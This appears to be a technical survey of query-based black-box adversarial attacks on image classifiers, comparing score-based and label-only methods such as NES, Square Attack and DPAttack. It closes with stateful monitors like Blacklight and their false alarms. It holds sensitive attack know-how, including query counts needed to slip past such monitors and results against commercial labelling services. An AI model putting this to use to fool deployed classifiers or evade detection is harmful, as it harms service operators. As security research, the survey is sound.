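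An estimate with a cosine of 0.014 is far worse than either of these. If the slopes roughly follow a bell curve, it gets 50.4% of the signs right, and a step along those signs achieves about 1.4% of what a step along the correct signs would. But an attacker who measures 50 new directions at each of 100 steps measures 5,000 in all, and as long as the gradient changes little along the way, the combined estimate has a cosine of about 0.14. Measuring each direction with a pair of opposite probes takes 10,000 queries in total, the limit that most papers set.

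### The limit for an attacker who knows nothing

For an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, least squares is the best way to combine the measurements, and the NES estimate comes close to it. For $k$ measurements of a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that with probability at least $1-p$

$$\langle \hat{g}_{\text{LSQ}}, g\rangle - \langle \hat{g}_{\text{NES}}, g\rangle \le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}\log^3\frac{k}{p}}\right)\|g\|^2$$

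where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger when the estimate points more nearly along $g$. The right-hand side vanishes as $d$ outgrows $k$.

The proved bound is too loose to be of much use at realistic sizes. For 100 queries and 300,000 pixel values, the researchers calculate it as 1.25 times $\|g\|^2$, although the least-squares inner product can never exceed $\|g\|^2$. The reasoning behind the proof is more convincing. Least squares differs from NES only in correcting for the overlap between directions, and random directions in so many dimensions hardly overlap. Standard results on random matrices put the correction at about 4% for these sizes, so the conclusion holds even though the bound doesn't establish it.

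Compressed sensing could get around this limit if most of the numbers in a gradient were close to zero, because it can recover a long list of such numbers from few measurements. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry checked 5,000 image gradients, both pixel by pixel and after two standard image transforms, and did not find this property. But the gradients have other regularities that an attacker can use.

### Successive steps and neighbouring pixels

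The first regularity is that the gradient changes slowly. Successive gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an attack that discards its old estimate after each step, as NES does, loses most of the information from its last queries. The gradients were still clearly correlated when the researchers took single steps of Euclidean length 4, which is close to the total change that attacks usually permit.

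Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes. The researchers averaged the gradient within square tiles and found that the result stayed fairly well aligned with the original, even for large tiles. An attacker can therefore estimate one slope per colour for each tile instead of each pixel. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels cut the number of unknowns by a factor of 36, from 268,203 to about 7,450. Fifty directions then give a cosine of 0.08 with the tiled gradient, up from 0.014 with the full gradient.

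Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used both regularities in one attack by treating gradient estimation as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the result of that action. The attack keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient of the classifier's loss and repeats four steps.

1. Draw a random direction $u$ with one entry per tile and colour, and form two variants of the guess, $v + \delta u$ and $v - \delta u$.
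2. Query the current image shifted slightly along each variant.
3. Move $v$ towards the variant that raised the loss more, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. Move the image a small step along $v$, and start again with the same $v$.

Each update to the image takes two queries. In the same experiments, NES took 100 samples per update under the maximum-change norm. The researchers ran both attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v3 as the target and a limit of 10,000 queries. Neither attack aimed for a particular wrong class. These are the results for the maximum-change norm.

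| Attack | Failed | Average queries per success | Average on images that NES also solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, successive gradients only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, both regularities | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images NES attacked successfully, reusing old gradients saved 30% of the queries, and tiling cut the remaining queries by 42%. Under the Euclidean norm, the failure rate fell from 34.4% to 15.5%, and the average number of queries on the images NES attacked successfully fell from 2,938 to 999. This saving is given as fivefold in the paper's text, but the figures in its table give a factor of 2.9.

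### Searching a smaller space

Tiling restricts the attack to fewer numbers than the image has, as did ZOO's 32-by-32 grid for ImageNet. AutoZOOM can also enlarge a small grid of changes to full size, or it can use a learned method instead. For the learned method, Tu and colleagues trained an autoencoder on images unrelated to the attack. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it, and the attack uses the rebuilding half to turn a short list of numbers into a full-size change.

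In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet photographs, ZOO succeeded on 76% and needed 2.2 million queries on average to reach its first success, while AutoZOOM with plain enlargement succeeded on all of them and needed 14,229. Both attacks searched the same small space, and the difference came mainly from how they estimated gradients. In each iteration, ZOO used 256 queries to test 128 coordinates separately, while AutoZOOM used two to test one random direction that changed every coordinate at once. AutoZOOM's changes to the images were also about three times as large as ZOO's at first success, by the paper's measure.

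Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM with and without the smaller space. Using it saved 35 to 40% of the queries on the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and at least 95% on ImageNet, where the full-size version could not succeed within 200,000 queries. The square-root formula predicts this larger gain for larger images. The autoencoder helped less consistently, cutting the average number of queries from 624 to 259 in one CIFAR-10 setting but only from 14,229 to 13,525 on ImageNet. It also has to be trained before the attack.

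Changing pixels only in coarse patches rules out most adversarial examples, but the 100% success rate on ImageNet suggests that many remain.

### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker who has their own model for the same task can compute that model's gradient exactly and use it as a first guess for the target's gradient. By the formula above, a guess with a cosine of 0.1 to the target's gradient would be as useful as 2,682 random directions on an Inception-v3 input.

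*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a method by Yan, Guo and Zhang that takes the gradients of several substitute models and estimates the target's gradient only within the space they span. If the substitutes resemble the target, that small space contains a useful direction, which the queries are used to find. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that the query count leaves out the computation needed to train the substitutes, which is particularly heavy for ImageNet. The objection is weaker when an attacker can download a suitable model or reuse the same substitutes to attack many images.

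### SignHunter

An attack under the maximum-change norm needs only the gradient's signs, so Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter searches for them directly. It guesses a sign for every pixel value, moves each value by the full permitted amount in that direction, and queries the classifier with the result. It then tries flipping all the signs, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values, keeping a flip only if the score improves.

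The logistic classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) shows how this works. The input is again (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the maximum change is 0.3, and the attacker wants a score below 0.5.

| Query | Signs tried | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + | 0.810 | starting guess |
| 2 | − − − | 0.634 | keep |
| 3 | + + − | 0.760 | undo |
| 4 | − − + | 0.701 | undo |
| 5 | + − − | 0.852 | undo |
| 6 | − + − | 0.488 | label flips |

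The projected-gradient attack reached the same altered input after 12 probes. Those probes stayed close to the current input and only measured slopes. Each SignHunter query makes the full permitted change, so any of them may itself be an adversarial example.

For an image with $n$ values, a complete search takes about $2n$ queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proved that its result is at least as good as a single step along the true gradient's signs, as long as the straight-line approximation holds. A complete search would take 536,406 queries for an Inception-v3 input, so the guarantee is of no practical use there. In practice, the attack usually succeeds long before the search is complete. Flipping the signs in a large block tests whether most of them are right, weighted by the size of the slopes, and one query can correct thousands of signs at once.

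SignHunter fooled an ordinary MNIST classifier on every image with an average of 12 queries. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and both norms, the researchers report 2.5 times fewer queries and 3.8 times fewer failures than earlier attacks. SignHunter is weaker under the Euclidean norm because it always changes every value by the same amount, which spreads the allowance thinly. On a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, an allowance of 3 lets it change each pixel by only about 0.1, while another attack could concentrate the change on a few pixels. On ImageNet under this norm, the bandit attack was more efficient at success rates above about 35%.

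### Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues based Square Attack on random search, a method from 1963 that proposes a random change and keeps it if the result is better. The attack does not try to recover signs systematically. For the maximum-change norm, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in each stripe up or down by the full $\epsilon$ at random.
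2. Pick a square at a random position. On an Inception-v3 input it is 67 pixels wide at first, and it shrinks on a fixed schedule to 4.
3. For each colour, choose up or down at random and set the whole square to that limit.
4. Query the image. Keep the square if the margin loss fell, and otherwise restore what was there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label flips or the budget runs out.

The attack doesn't estimate a gradient, but it relies on prior knowledge, so it doesn't contradict the least-squares result. The researchers had observed that successful changes usually push nearly every pixel value to its limit, so the attack considers only such changes. The squares exploit the structure of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window, and for a given area a square contains the most complete windows.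 A square of 36 pixels contains 16 windows of 3 by 3, a strip of 3 by 12 contains 10, and 36 scattered pixels may contain none.

The researchers tested these choices one by one on ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a maximum change of 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per colour took 73. Rectangles of the same average area took 93. Without the striped start, the average rose from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. All these versions fooled the network on every image, so the averages are comparable.

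On the same network, SignHunter averaged 129 queries and the bandit attack 727. On Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 197 queries, SignHunter 471 and the bandit attack 957, and Square Attack also failed least often. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, Square Attack's median was a single query, so for at least half of the photographs the random stripes fooled the network before the attack had used any score. This result reflects how fragile the network is at this perturbation bound more than how much information its scores contain.

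The large moves also help against gradient masking, a condition in some networks where the slopes near the original image are tiny or misleading, which weakens any attack that relies on small probes. On one hardened digit classifier under the Euclidean norm, projected gradient descent with access to the weights and 100 restarts left 36.0% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 2.4%.

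Square Attack's empirical results are stronger than its theoretical guarantee. The paper proves that random search converges for smooth functions when the perturbation is unbounded, but only for a version that performs worse, in which signs are chosen independently within each square. The recommended version uses uniform squares and could in principle get stuck, because the effects of a square with an even side would cancel exactly if the slopes alternated in sign like a checkerboard. This seems to matter little in practice because neighbouring slopes tend to be alike.

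### Counts in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on defences provide up-to-date query counts because they run the standard attacks on undefended networks as a baseline. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table come from Javeri and colleagues (October 2026), and the ImageNet figures come from *Random Logit Scaling* (July). All the attacks are untargeted, with a maximum change of 0.05. Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of queries per success.

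| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, budget 1,000 | ImageNet, ResNet-50, budget 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4%, 112 | 100%, 74 |
| Bandit | 98.0%, 186 | 99.6%, 428 |
| SignHunter | 99.0%, 230 | 100%, 314 |
| NES | not run | 99.3%, 1,406 |

The average of 74 is almost the same as the 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured in 2019. For this kind of attack, the large reductions in queries seem to have come between 2017 and 2019, with little change since. The ImageNet network takes fewer queries to attack than the CIFAR-10 one, even though its images are far larger, so the number of queries depends little on dimension when an attack exploits the structure of images.

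Javeri and colleagues also attacked ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches rather than sliding small filters across it. Square Attack still succeeded on 97.9% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 76.5% for the bandit attack, so convolutional filters can't be the whole reason squares work.

Some newer work aims for smaller or less visible changes to the image instead of fewer queries. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares Square Attack with a method that follows a smoothed version of the score. Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images tested from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The smoothing method made much smaller changes, but it failed on some of the ImageNet images. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses an image generator and compares attacks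 by the quality of the altered images at set query limits.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

Most papers average queries only over the images on which the attack succeeded, so succeeding on hard images raises an attack's average. In the results of Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, the bandit attack with successive gradients averaged 1,781 queries against 1,735 for NES, but it failed half as often. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly instead count each failure as using the full query budget. By that method, NES averages about 3,570 queries per image, this simpler bandit attack 2,730 and the full bandit attack 1,530.

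Another remedy is to compare attacks only on images where all of them succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this for the Euclidean norm. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries on Inception-v3, and SimBA, an attack that tries one fixed pattern at a time, averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647 on the images where both of them and the bandit attack succeeded.

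The query budget affects the average for the same reason. On ResNet-50, Javeri and colleagues stopped the bandit attack at 1,000 queries and reported an average of 252, with 87.1% success. *Random Logit Scaling* allowed 10,000 queries and reported an average of 428, with 99.6% success. Even within one experiment, a few difficult images can raise the average far above the median. Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, with a median of 24.

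The perturbation bound and the attacker's goal matter at least as much. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found no standard practice for setting the bound, and their attack needed 12 queries on MNIST with a maximum change of 0.3, six times the usual figure for ImageNet. Under the Euclidean bound that Javeri and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed 466 queries instead of 112 and succeeded on only 87.8% of images. AutoZOOM's 14,000 queries on ImageNet are for a targeted attack that is also designed to keep the change small, so that figure is not comparable with the bandit attack's 1,117.

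Errors in the code can change the results. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published bandit code skipped a preprocessing step when it selected the images that the network had classified correctly. After they fixed this, the failure rate on VGG-16 under the maximum-change norm dropped from 8.4% to 2.0%. There is no such explanation for SignHunter's averages on ResNet-50, which were 129 queries in their tests and 314 in *Random Logit Scaling*, with the same bound and budget. A twofold difference between attacks in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

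## How much harder is the attack when a service returns few scores or only a label?

Withholding scores makes the attack harder, but much less than it seemed to in 2018. That year, Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on one classifier and varied what the attacker could see. The median attack took about four times as many queries with one score as with all of them, and 234 times as many with only a label. Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the best of them need two to three times as many queries as the best score-based attacks on the same network.

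### The 2018 experiment

The attacker saw all the scores in the Inception-v3 test described earlier, which used 1,000 photographs and a maximum change of 0.05. The researchers also ran a version on 1,000 photographs in which the attacker saw only the top label and its score, and one on 100 photographs in which the attacker saw only the top label.

| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries | Compared with all scores |
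|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 1 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 4.3 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 234 |

The label-only test used only 100 images, so the drop in success from 93.6% to 90% could be due to chance, but the rise in queries is far too large to be.

The researchers' example of a paid service was Clarifai's image detector, which cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 if the service returned all the scores, $113 if it returned one score and $6,470 if it returned only labels.

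These figures are for targeted attacks. Returning only the top score hinders an untargeted attacker less. The correct class normally has the top score at the start, so the attacker can see that score and push it down until the label changes. The attacker can't use the margin loss, because it also needs the runner-up's score. If there are only two classes and their scores sum to one, though, the attacker can calculate the runner-up's score from the top one.

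### Attacking with one score

A targeted attacker who sees only the top score can't start from the original image. The target class isn't the top class there, so the service doesn't report its score and the attacker can't estimate the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead started from an image of the target class and worked back towards the original.

1. Take a photograph of the target class and clip it so that no pixel value differs from the original image by more than 0.5.
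2. Estimate the gradient of the target class's score with NES, using 50 samples, and take a step that raises the score.
3. Check that the service still reports the target class. If it doesn't, try a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, loosen the limit on the change and tighten it more slowly from then on.
4. Otherwise tighten the limit by 0.001 and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the limit has reached 0.05 and the target class is on top.

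The altered image thus starts out looking like the target class and gradually comes to look like the original, while the service keeps returning the target class. The same method works when a service returns the top five or ten classes, because the target class only has to stay on the list until the end.

Many of the extra queries are spent moving the image back toward the original. With the published settings, reducing the allowed distance from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds of 50 queries each, or 22,500 queries. That is already about twice the median for an attacker who sees all the scores and can start from the original image.

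### Making a score out of labels

For the label-only attack, the researchers kept this procedure and replaced the missing score with a measure of how firmly the image holds its label. They added small random changes to the image and counted how many of the resulting neighbours the classifier still assigned to the target class. In symbols, the substitute score is

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x + \mu\delta_i)$$

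where each $\delta_i$ is a list of random numbers between −1 and 1, and $\mu$ is the largest change to any pixel value, here 0.001. For a service that returns one label, $R$ is in effect 1 if that label is the target class and 0 if it is not. For a service that returns a ranked list without scores, $R$ is larger the higher the target class ranks.

Suppose 30 of 50 neighbours keep the label, which gives a substitute score of 0.60. After a small shift of the image, 35 keep it, and the score rises to 0.70. This is only weak evidence that the shift helped, because each score has a standard error of about 0.07. The method also needs the image to be close to the decision boundary. Farther inside the target class, all 50 neighbours keep the label after any small shift, so the estimated slope is zero. Tightening the limit on the change helps by repeatedly moving the image back towards the boundary.

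Each probe takes 50 queries instead of one, so a gradient estimate that took 50 queries takes 2,500. This factor of 50 accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold difference between the medians with one score and with none. The 234-fold gap therefore mostly reflects one query-intensive way of using labels, and was a poor guide to what a better method could do.

### Turning skiers into a dog

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-score attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service sorted images into several thousand classes but published no list of them. It returned up to ten labels per image, and the number varied. The scores appeared to be neither probabilities nor logits.

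The original photograph showed skiers, and the service's labels for it included "skiing" and "ski". The researchers arbitrarily chose "dog" as the target, which was not among those labels. They started from a picture of a dog and allowed a maximum change of 0.1 from the original, twice the bound in their ImageNet tests. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service ranked "Dog" first at 91%, followed by "Dog Like Mammal" at 87% and "Snow" at 84%.

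This one success shows that a targeted attack is possible even when the service returns an incomplete list of uncalibrated scores. But the researchers attacked only one photograph and did not report how many queries it took, so we can infer little about how often such an attack would succeed or how many queries it would need.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

A label changes abruptly, but the distance to the place where it changes usually varies smoothly. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, built an attack on this observation. For an original image $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$, they defined

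$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\left(x_0 + \lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y_0\right\}$$

where $f$ is the label the classifier returns and $\theta$ is a direction. The value $g(\theta)$ is how far the attacker must go along that direction before the label becomes wrong. For a targeted attack, the label has to become the target class instead.

The attacker measures $g$ by binary search, starting with one distance at which the label is right and a larger one at which it is wrong. Each query at the midpoint halves the interval. Cheng and colleagues then turned the direction slightly, measured the distance again and used the difference to estimate a gradient, averaging over 20 random turns. This is the same zeroth-order method as in a score-based attack, except that it lowers a distance instead of a score, and each measurement takes several queries.

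On ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the target, their untargeted attack reached an average Euclidean distance of 6.98 from the original image after 71,100 queries and 3.11 after 237,342. Brendel's earlier attack, which takes random steps along the decision boundary, reached 3.77 after 260,797. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 1.94 with access to the model's weights.

Many later attacks estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker takes an image on the boundary, queries random neighbours and notes which side each falls on. Averaging the steps that led to the wrong label, and subtracting those that led back to the right one, gives the estimate. CGBA, a 2023 attack, uses this direction to choose a plane, then follows a semicircle in that plane from the current image towards the original. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks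 in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, explain that CGBA uses a semicircle because, if the boundary is flat, the curve crosses it at the point closest to the original.

Under the maximum-change norm, searching over signs works better. RayS, from 2020, moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, flips the signs of one block at a time, and keeps a flip if it reduces the distance to the boundary. It is similar to SignHunter but uses this distance instead of the score.

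The logistic classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) is an example, assuming its inputs may take any value. Along the signs (−1, −1, −1), the label flips at a distance of 0.667. The attacker flips the second sign and queries the point at the same distance along (−1, 1, −1). The label is wrong there too, so the boundary is at least as close in this direction. Queries at 0.333, 0.167, 0.25 and 0.292 then place it between 0.25 and 0.292, within the maximum change of 0.3 from the earlier examples. If the attacker had flipped the first sign instead, the query at 0.667 would have returned the original label, and that one query would have been enough to reject the flip.

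ADBA (2025) saves more queries by testing two candidate flips at the same distance. It shortens the distance only until one of them stops fooling the classifier, which is enough to identify the better flip without finding exactly where each boundary lies.

### A better first guess

These searches waste many queries if they start in a poor direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, found a better starting direction that requires no queries. Their attack, DPAttack, splits the image into small blocks and breaks each one into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does. It then draws random noise that is strongest in the patterns that vary most across the image, turns the noise back into pixel values and keeps only the signs. The researchers had found that networks tend to be most sensitive to these patterns.

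On ResNet-50, the largest change to any pixel value needed to reach the boundary averaged 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.363 along Gaussian noise and 0.518 along RayS's starting direction, which brightens every value equally. With a perturbation bound of 0.05, DPAttack therefore needs only a small further reduction. For the rest of the search, it flips the signs of whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign. At the image size tested, an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values but only about 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the block size.

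DPAttack makes up for poor feedback with prior knowledge about images, as the bandit attack and Square Attack did for score-based attacks.

### The gap in untargeted attacks

The table shows untargeted attacks on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the target and a maximum change of 0.05. The label-only figures come from Liu and colleagues, who used 200 images and a budget of 5,000 queries. The score-based figures, given earlier, come from *Random Logit Scaling*, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The averages cover only successful attacks.

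| Attack | What the attacker sees | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 100% | 74 |
| SignHunter | Scores | 100% | 314 |
| NES | Scores | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| DPAttack | Label | 100% | 180 |
| ADBA | Label | 100% | 249 |
| RayS | Label | 100% | 522 |
| TtBA | Label | 67.5% | 1,441 |

DPAttack needs 2.4 times as many queries as Square Attack, but fewer than SignHunter or NES. The query budgets differed, but this doesn't distort the comparison with Square Attack because both attacks succeeded on every image. The exact ratio is still uncertain because the images and code also differed, and SignHunter's earlier average of 129 queries would rank it ahead of DPAttack.

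*Random Logit Scaling* says that attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands without them. This is still roughly true of TtBA, which estimates the boundary's orientation, but no longer of the sign-searching attacks. Javeri and colleagues call score-based attacks "generally stronger", citing the 2018 experiment. Square Attack's lead supports their claim, but the 2018 figures greatly overstate the current difference for untargeted attacks.

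Query counts are also low because ResNet-50 is easy to fool. A version of DPAttack with a fixed block size fooled it on 37% of the images within ten queries, too few for the search to have learned much from the labels. Against an ImageNet network trained to resist adversarial examples, the same version succeeded on only about half the images within 1,000 queries.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services without using their scores, again with a maximum change of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on 100% of the images at Google and Imagga, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent, averaging about 20 queries at each. These results are much broader than the one for the single photograph of skiers, but the goal was easier because an untargeted attack counted as successful if the top label changed. Such services often return several correct labels with similar scores. In Google's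 own sample response, "Street" leads "Snapshot" by only 0.02, and swapping the two would change the top label without producing a real mistake.

### The gap in targeted attacks

Targeted attacks without scores still take many queries. Swaminathan and Akgün tested them on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each made up of an original and an image of the target class. Their attack first blends the original into the smooth areas of the target image, preserving the target image's edges because they help it keep its label. It then switches to a version of CGBA.

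On ResNet-50, the median Euclidean distance between the adversarial image and the original was 41.1 after 1,000 queries, 8.8 after 10,000 and 4.0 after 20,000. So with a perturbation bound of 4, about half of these attacks succeed within 20,000 queries, and hardly any are likely to succeed within 1,000.

In *GSBA^K*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) report targeted attacks on the same network with all the scores visible. Their attack follows the same kind of semicircle as CGBA but uses the scores to find a better starting point and to estimate which way the boundary faces. It gives more weight to neighbours that change the target class's score more, whereas a label-only attacker can tell only which side of the boundary each neighbour is on. With a bound of 4, the attack succeeded on 36.3% of image pairs after 5,000 queries, 71.6% after 10,000 and 92.2% after 20,000. These figures suggest it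 would reach 50% after about 7,000 queries, around a third of the number the label-only attack needs.

The two attacks move along the boundary in a similar way, so most of this difference probably comes from the scores. The comparison is approximate because the image pairs differ. Square Attack, which also receives all the scores, succeeded on 55.5% of pairs after 20,000 queries, hardly more than the label-only attack. It seems to lose its advantage when the change has to be small in Euclidean distance and the wrong class is fixed in advance.

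None of these newer tests repeats the 2018 conditions, a targeted attack under the maximum-change norm, so none gives a figure directly comparable to the factor of 234. Liu and colleagues did not solve this case either, and they note that their starting direction may be of limited use for steering an image towards a particular class.

### Attacks that do not need the scores

Hiding the scores doesn't affect a transfer attack, because the attacker computes the gradients on their own model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, tested 98 pairs of transfer methods for untargeted attacks under the maximum-change norm. The best pair, which applied many random transformations to each image and used several substitute models at once, averaged 78.5% success across the target models.

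The success of an attack that uses a substitute model depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Zheng and colleagues found that a shared architecture was not a reliable sign of this resemblance. Adversarial examples sometimes transferred well between convolutional networks and vision transformers, and transfer was better predicted by whether the two models were vulnerable to similar patterns of change in the input.

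Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred, although making them took no queries. An attacker can make several candidates from different substitute models and submit each one, and the returned label alone shows whether it worked.

Substitute models also help attackers who do query the target. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the strongest label-only attack and the strongest score-based attack both used a substitute to guide their search. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds gradients from substitute models to a search for the nearest boundary. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore use a good substitute to replace some of the missing information without sending more queries.

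## Why do the attack's queries stand out to a monitor?

A score-based attack sends a service dozens or thousands of slightly altered copies of one image, because the attacker can measure a slope only from nearby points and needs many of them. A query monitor is a program that stores past queries and looks for such clusters of near-copies, on the assumption that honest traffic rarely contains them. Papers usually call it a stateful defence, because its verdict on an image depends on earlier queries. The claims about the attacker hold up well, but the assumption about honest traffic depends on what the customers send and is false for video.

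### How close the probes lie

A probe has to stay close to the current image, because a large step no longer measures the slope there. In the logistic example, a step of 0.1 gives the correct first slope of 0.393, a step of 1 gives 0.342, and a step of 4 gives only 0.125.

For NES, the distance follows from the size of the noise and the number of pixel values. If a probe adds independent Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to each of $d$ values, its Euclidean distance from the current image is

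$$\|\sigma u\| \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$ and the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input, this distance is about 0.52. The other distances in the table follow from the attacks' published settings with a maximum change of 0.05. The last row assumes that corresponding values in two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.25.

| Pair of images | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
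| The current image and a NES probe | 0.52 |
| Two NES probes along different directions | 0.73 |
| Two opposite NES probes | 1.04 |
| The current image before and after a NES step of 0.01 | 5.2 |
| Square Attack's best image so far and its next try | at most 11.6 early on, 0.7 at the end |
| The original and any image within the perturbation bound | at most 26 |
| Two unrelated photographs | about 129 |

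A NES attack sends a tight cluster of 50 queries, moves a short distance, and sends another cluster. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that, for several attacks on ImageNet classifiers, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired photographs.

Square Attack doesn't measure slopes, so it doesn't need small steps. Its queries are still near-copies of one another, because the perturbation bound keeps them all close to the original image and each new query differs from the best one so far in a single square. Attacks that start from a picture of the target class, such as the partial-score attack, begin far from the original, but their successive queries are also close to one another.

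### How many near-copies an attack needs

A usable gradient estimate takes many queries, and even Square Attack averages 74 per photograph on an undefended ResNet-50. Li and colleagues tested how few queries an attack would have to make to escape their monitor, Blacklight, which compares small pieces of each image with pieces of earlier ones. They recorded complete attacks and kept only an evenly spaced sample of each one's queries. With 50 queries left per attack, Blacklight detected all the attacks by NES and by ECO, a score-based method that searches for a good combination of fixed changes. With ten left, it detected 95% of the NES attacks and all the ECO attacks.

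They also simulated an attacker who knows the exact gradient and needs only one query per step. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight detected it every time. Projected gradient descent took 3.1 queries, and Blacklight detected 81% of the attacks. Estimating gradients more efficiently would therefore not hide an attack unless it cut the number of queries to about three.

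If an attack succeeds on its first query, the monitor has no earlier near-copy to compare that query with. This can happen with a transfer attack, or with Square Attack when its random starting stripes are enough to fool the classifier.

### When honest customers send near-copies

To test how often honest users' queries resemble each other, researchers usually shuffle a standard photo collection and count how many images a monitor flags. This test is easy for a monitor because such collections contain few near-copies. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) added film frames, street scenes recorded from a moving car, and night-time footage from aircraft. They tested Blacklight and PIHA, a 2023 monitor that hashes an image's visual features. The table shows the share of honest users' images that each monitor flagged.

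| Images | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| Street scenes | 2.17% | 1.43% |
| Aerial footage | 16.92% | needs colour images |
| Successive, very similar film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% |

Security cameras are an even harder case, because the background hardly changes. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested sequences of 50 successive camera stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. For sequences of 50 randomly chosen photographs, the numbers were 0 and 18.

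Honest customers may also upload the same picture more than once, for example when an app retries after a lost connection. Blacklight always computes the same fingerprint for the same image, so it would flag an exact repeat. The closest evidence on inexact repeats comes from Lee and colleagues, who added fresh random noise to one image 50 times. Blacklight flagged 97 of 100 such sequences with the CIFAR-10 settings and 76 of 100 with the ImageNet settings.

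Making the monitor less sensitive doesn't solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight until it flagged none of the honest sequences, it detected only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet. So for Blacklight, at least, similarity between images distinguishes attackers from people who upload unrelated photographs, but not from customers who send footage.

### The first detector

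*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first monitor designed to catch someone making an adversarial example. The monitor stores each account's past queries separately and handles each new query in four steps.

1. A neural network, the encoder, converts the image to a list of 256 numbers.
2. The monitor measures the distance from this list to every list in the account's store and averages the 50 smallest distances.
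3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor flags the query. Otherwise it adds the new list to the store.
4. After a flag, the monitor empties the store, and the service can cancel the account.

The encoder is there because pixel distance is easy to manipulate. Shifting or rotating a picture slightly changes almost every pixel value, although a person sees the same picture. The researchers therefore trained the encoder to give similar lists to different versions of the same image, using the loss

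$$\ell = \|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2\right)$$

$e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, while $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the encodings of two different images. The first term pulls the encodings of the copies together, and the second pushes those of different images apart until the distance between them reaches the margin $m$, which the researchers set to $\sqrt{10}$. Storing encodings instead of pictures saves space and reduces the risk to customers' privacy.

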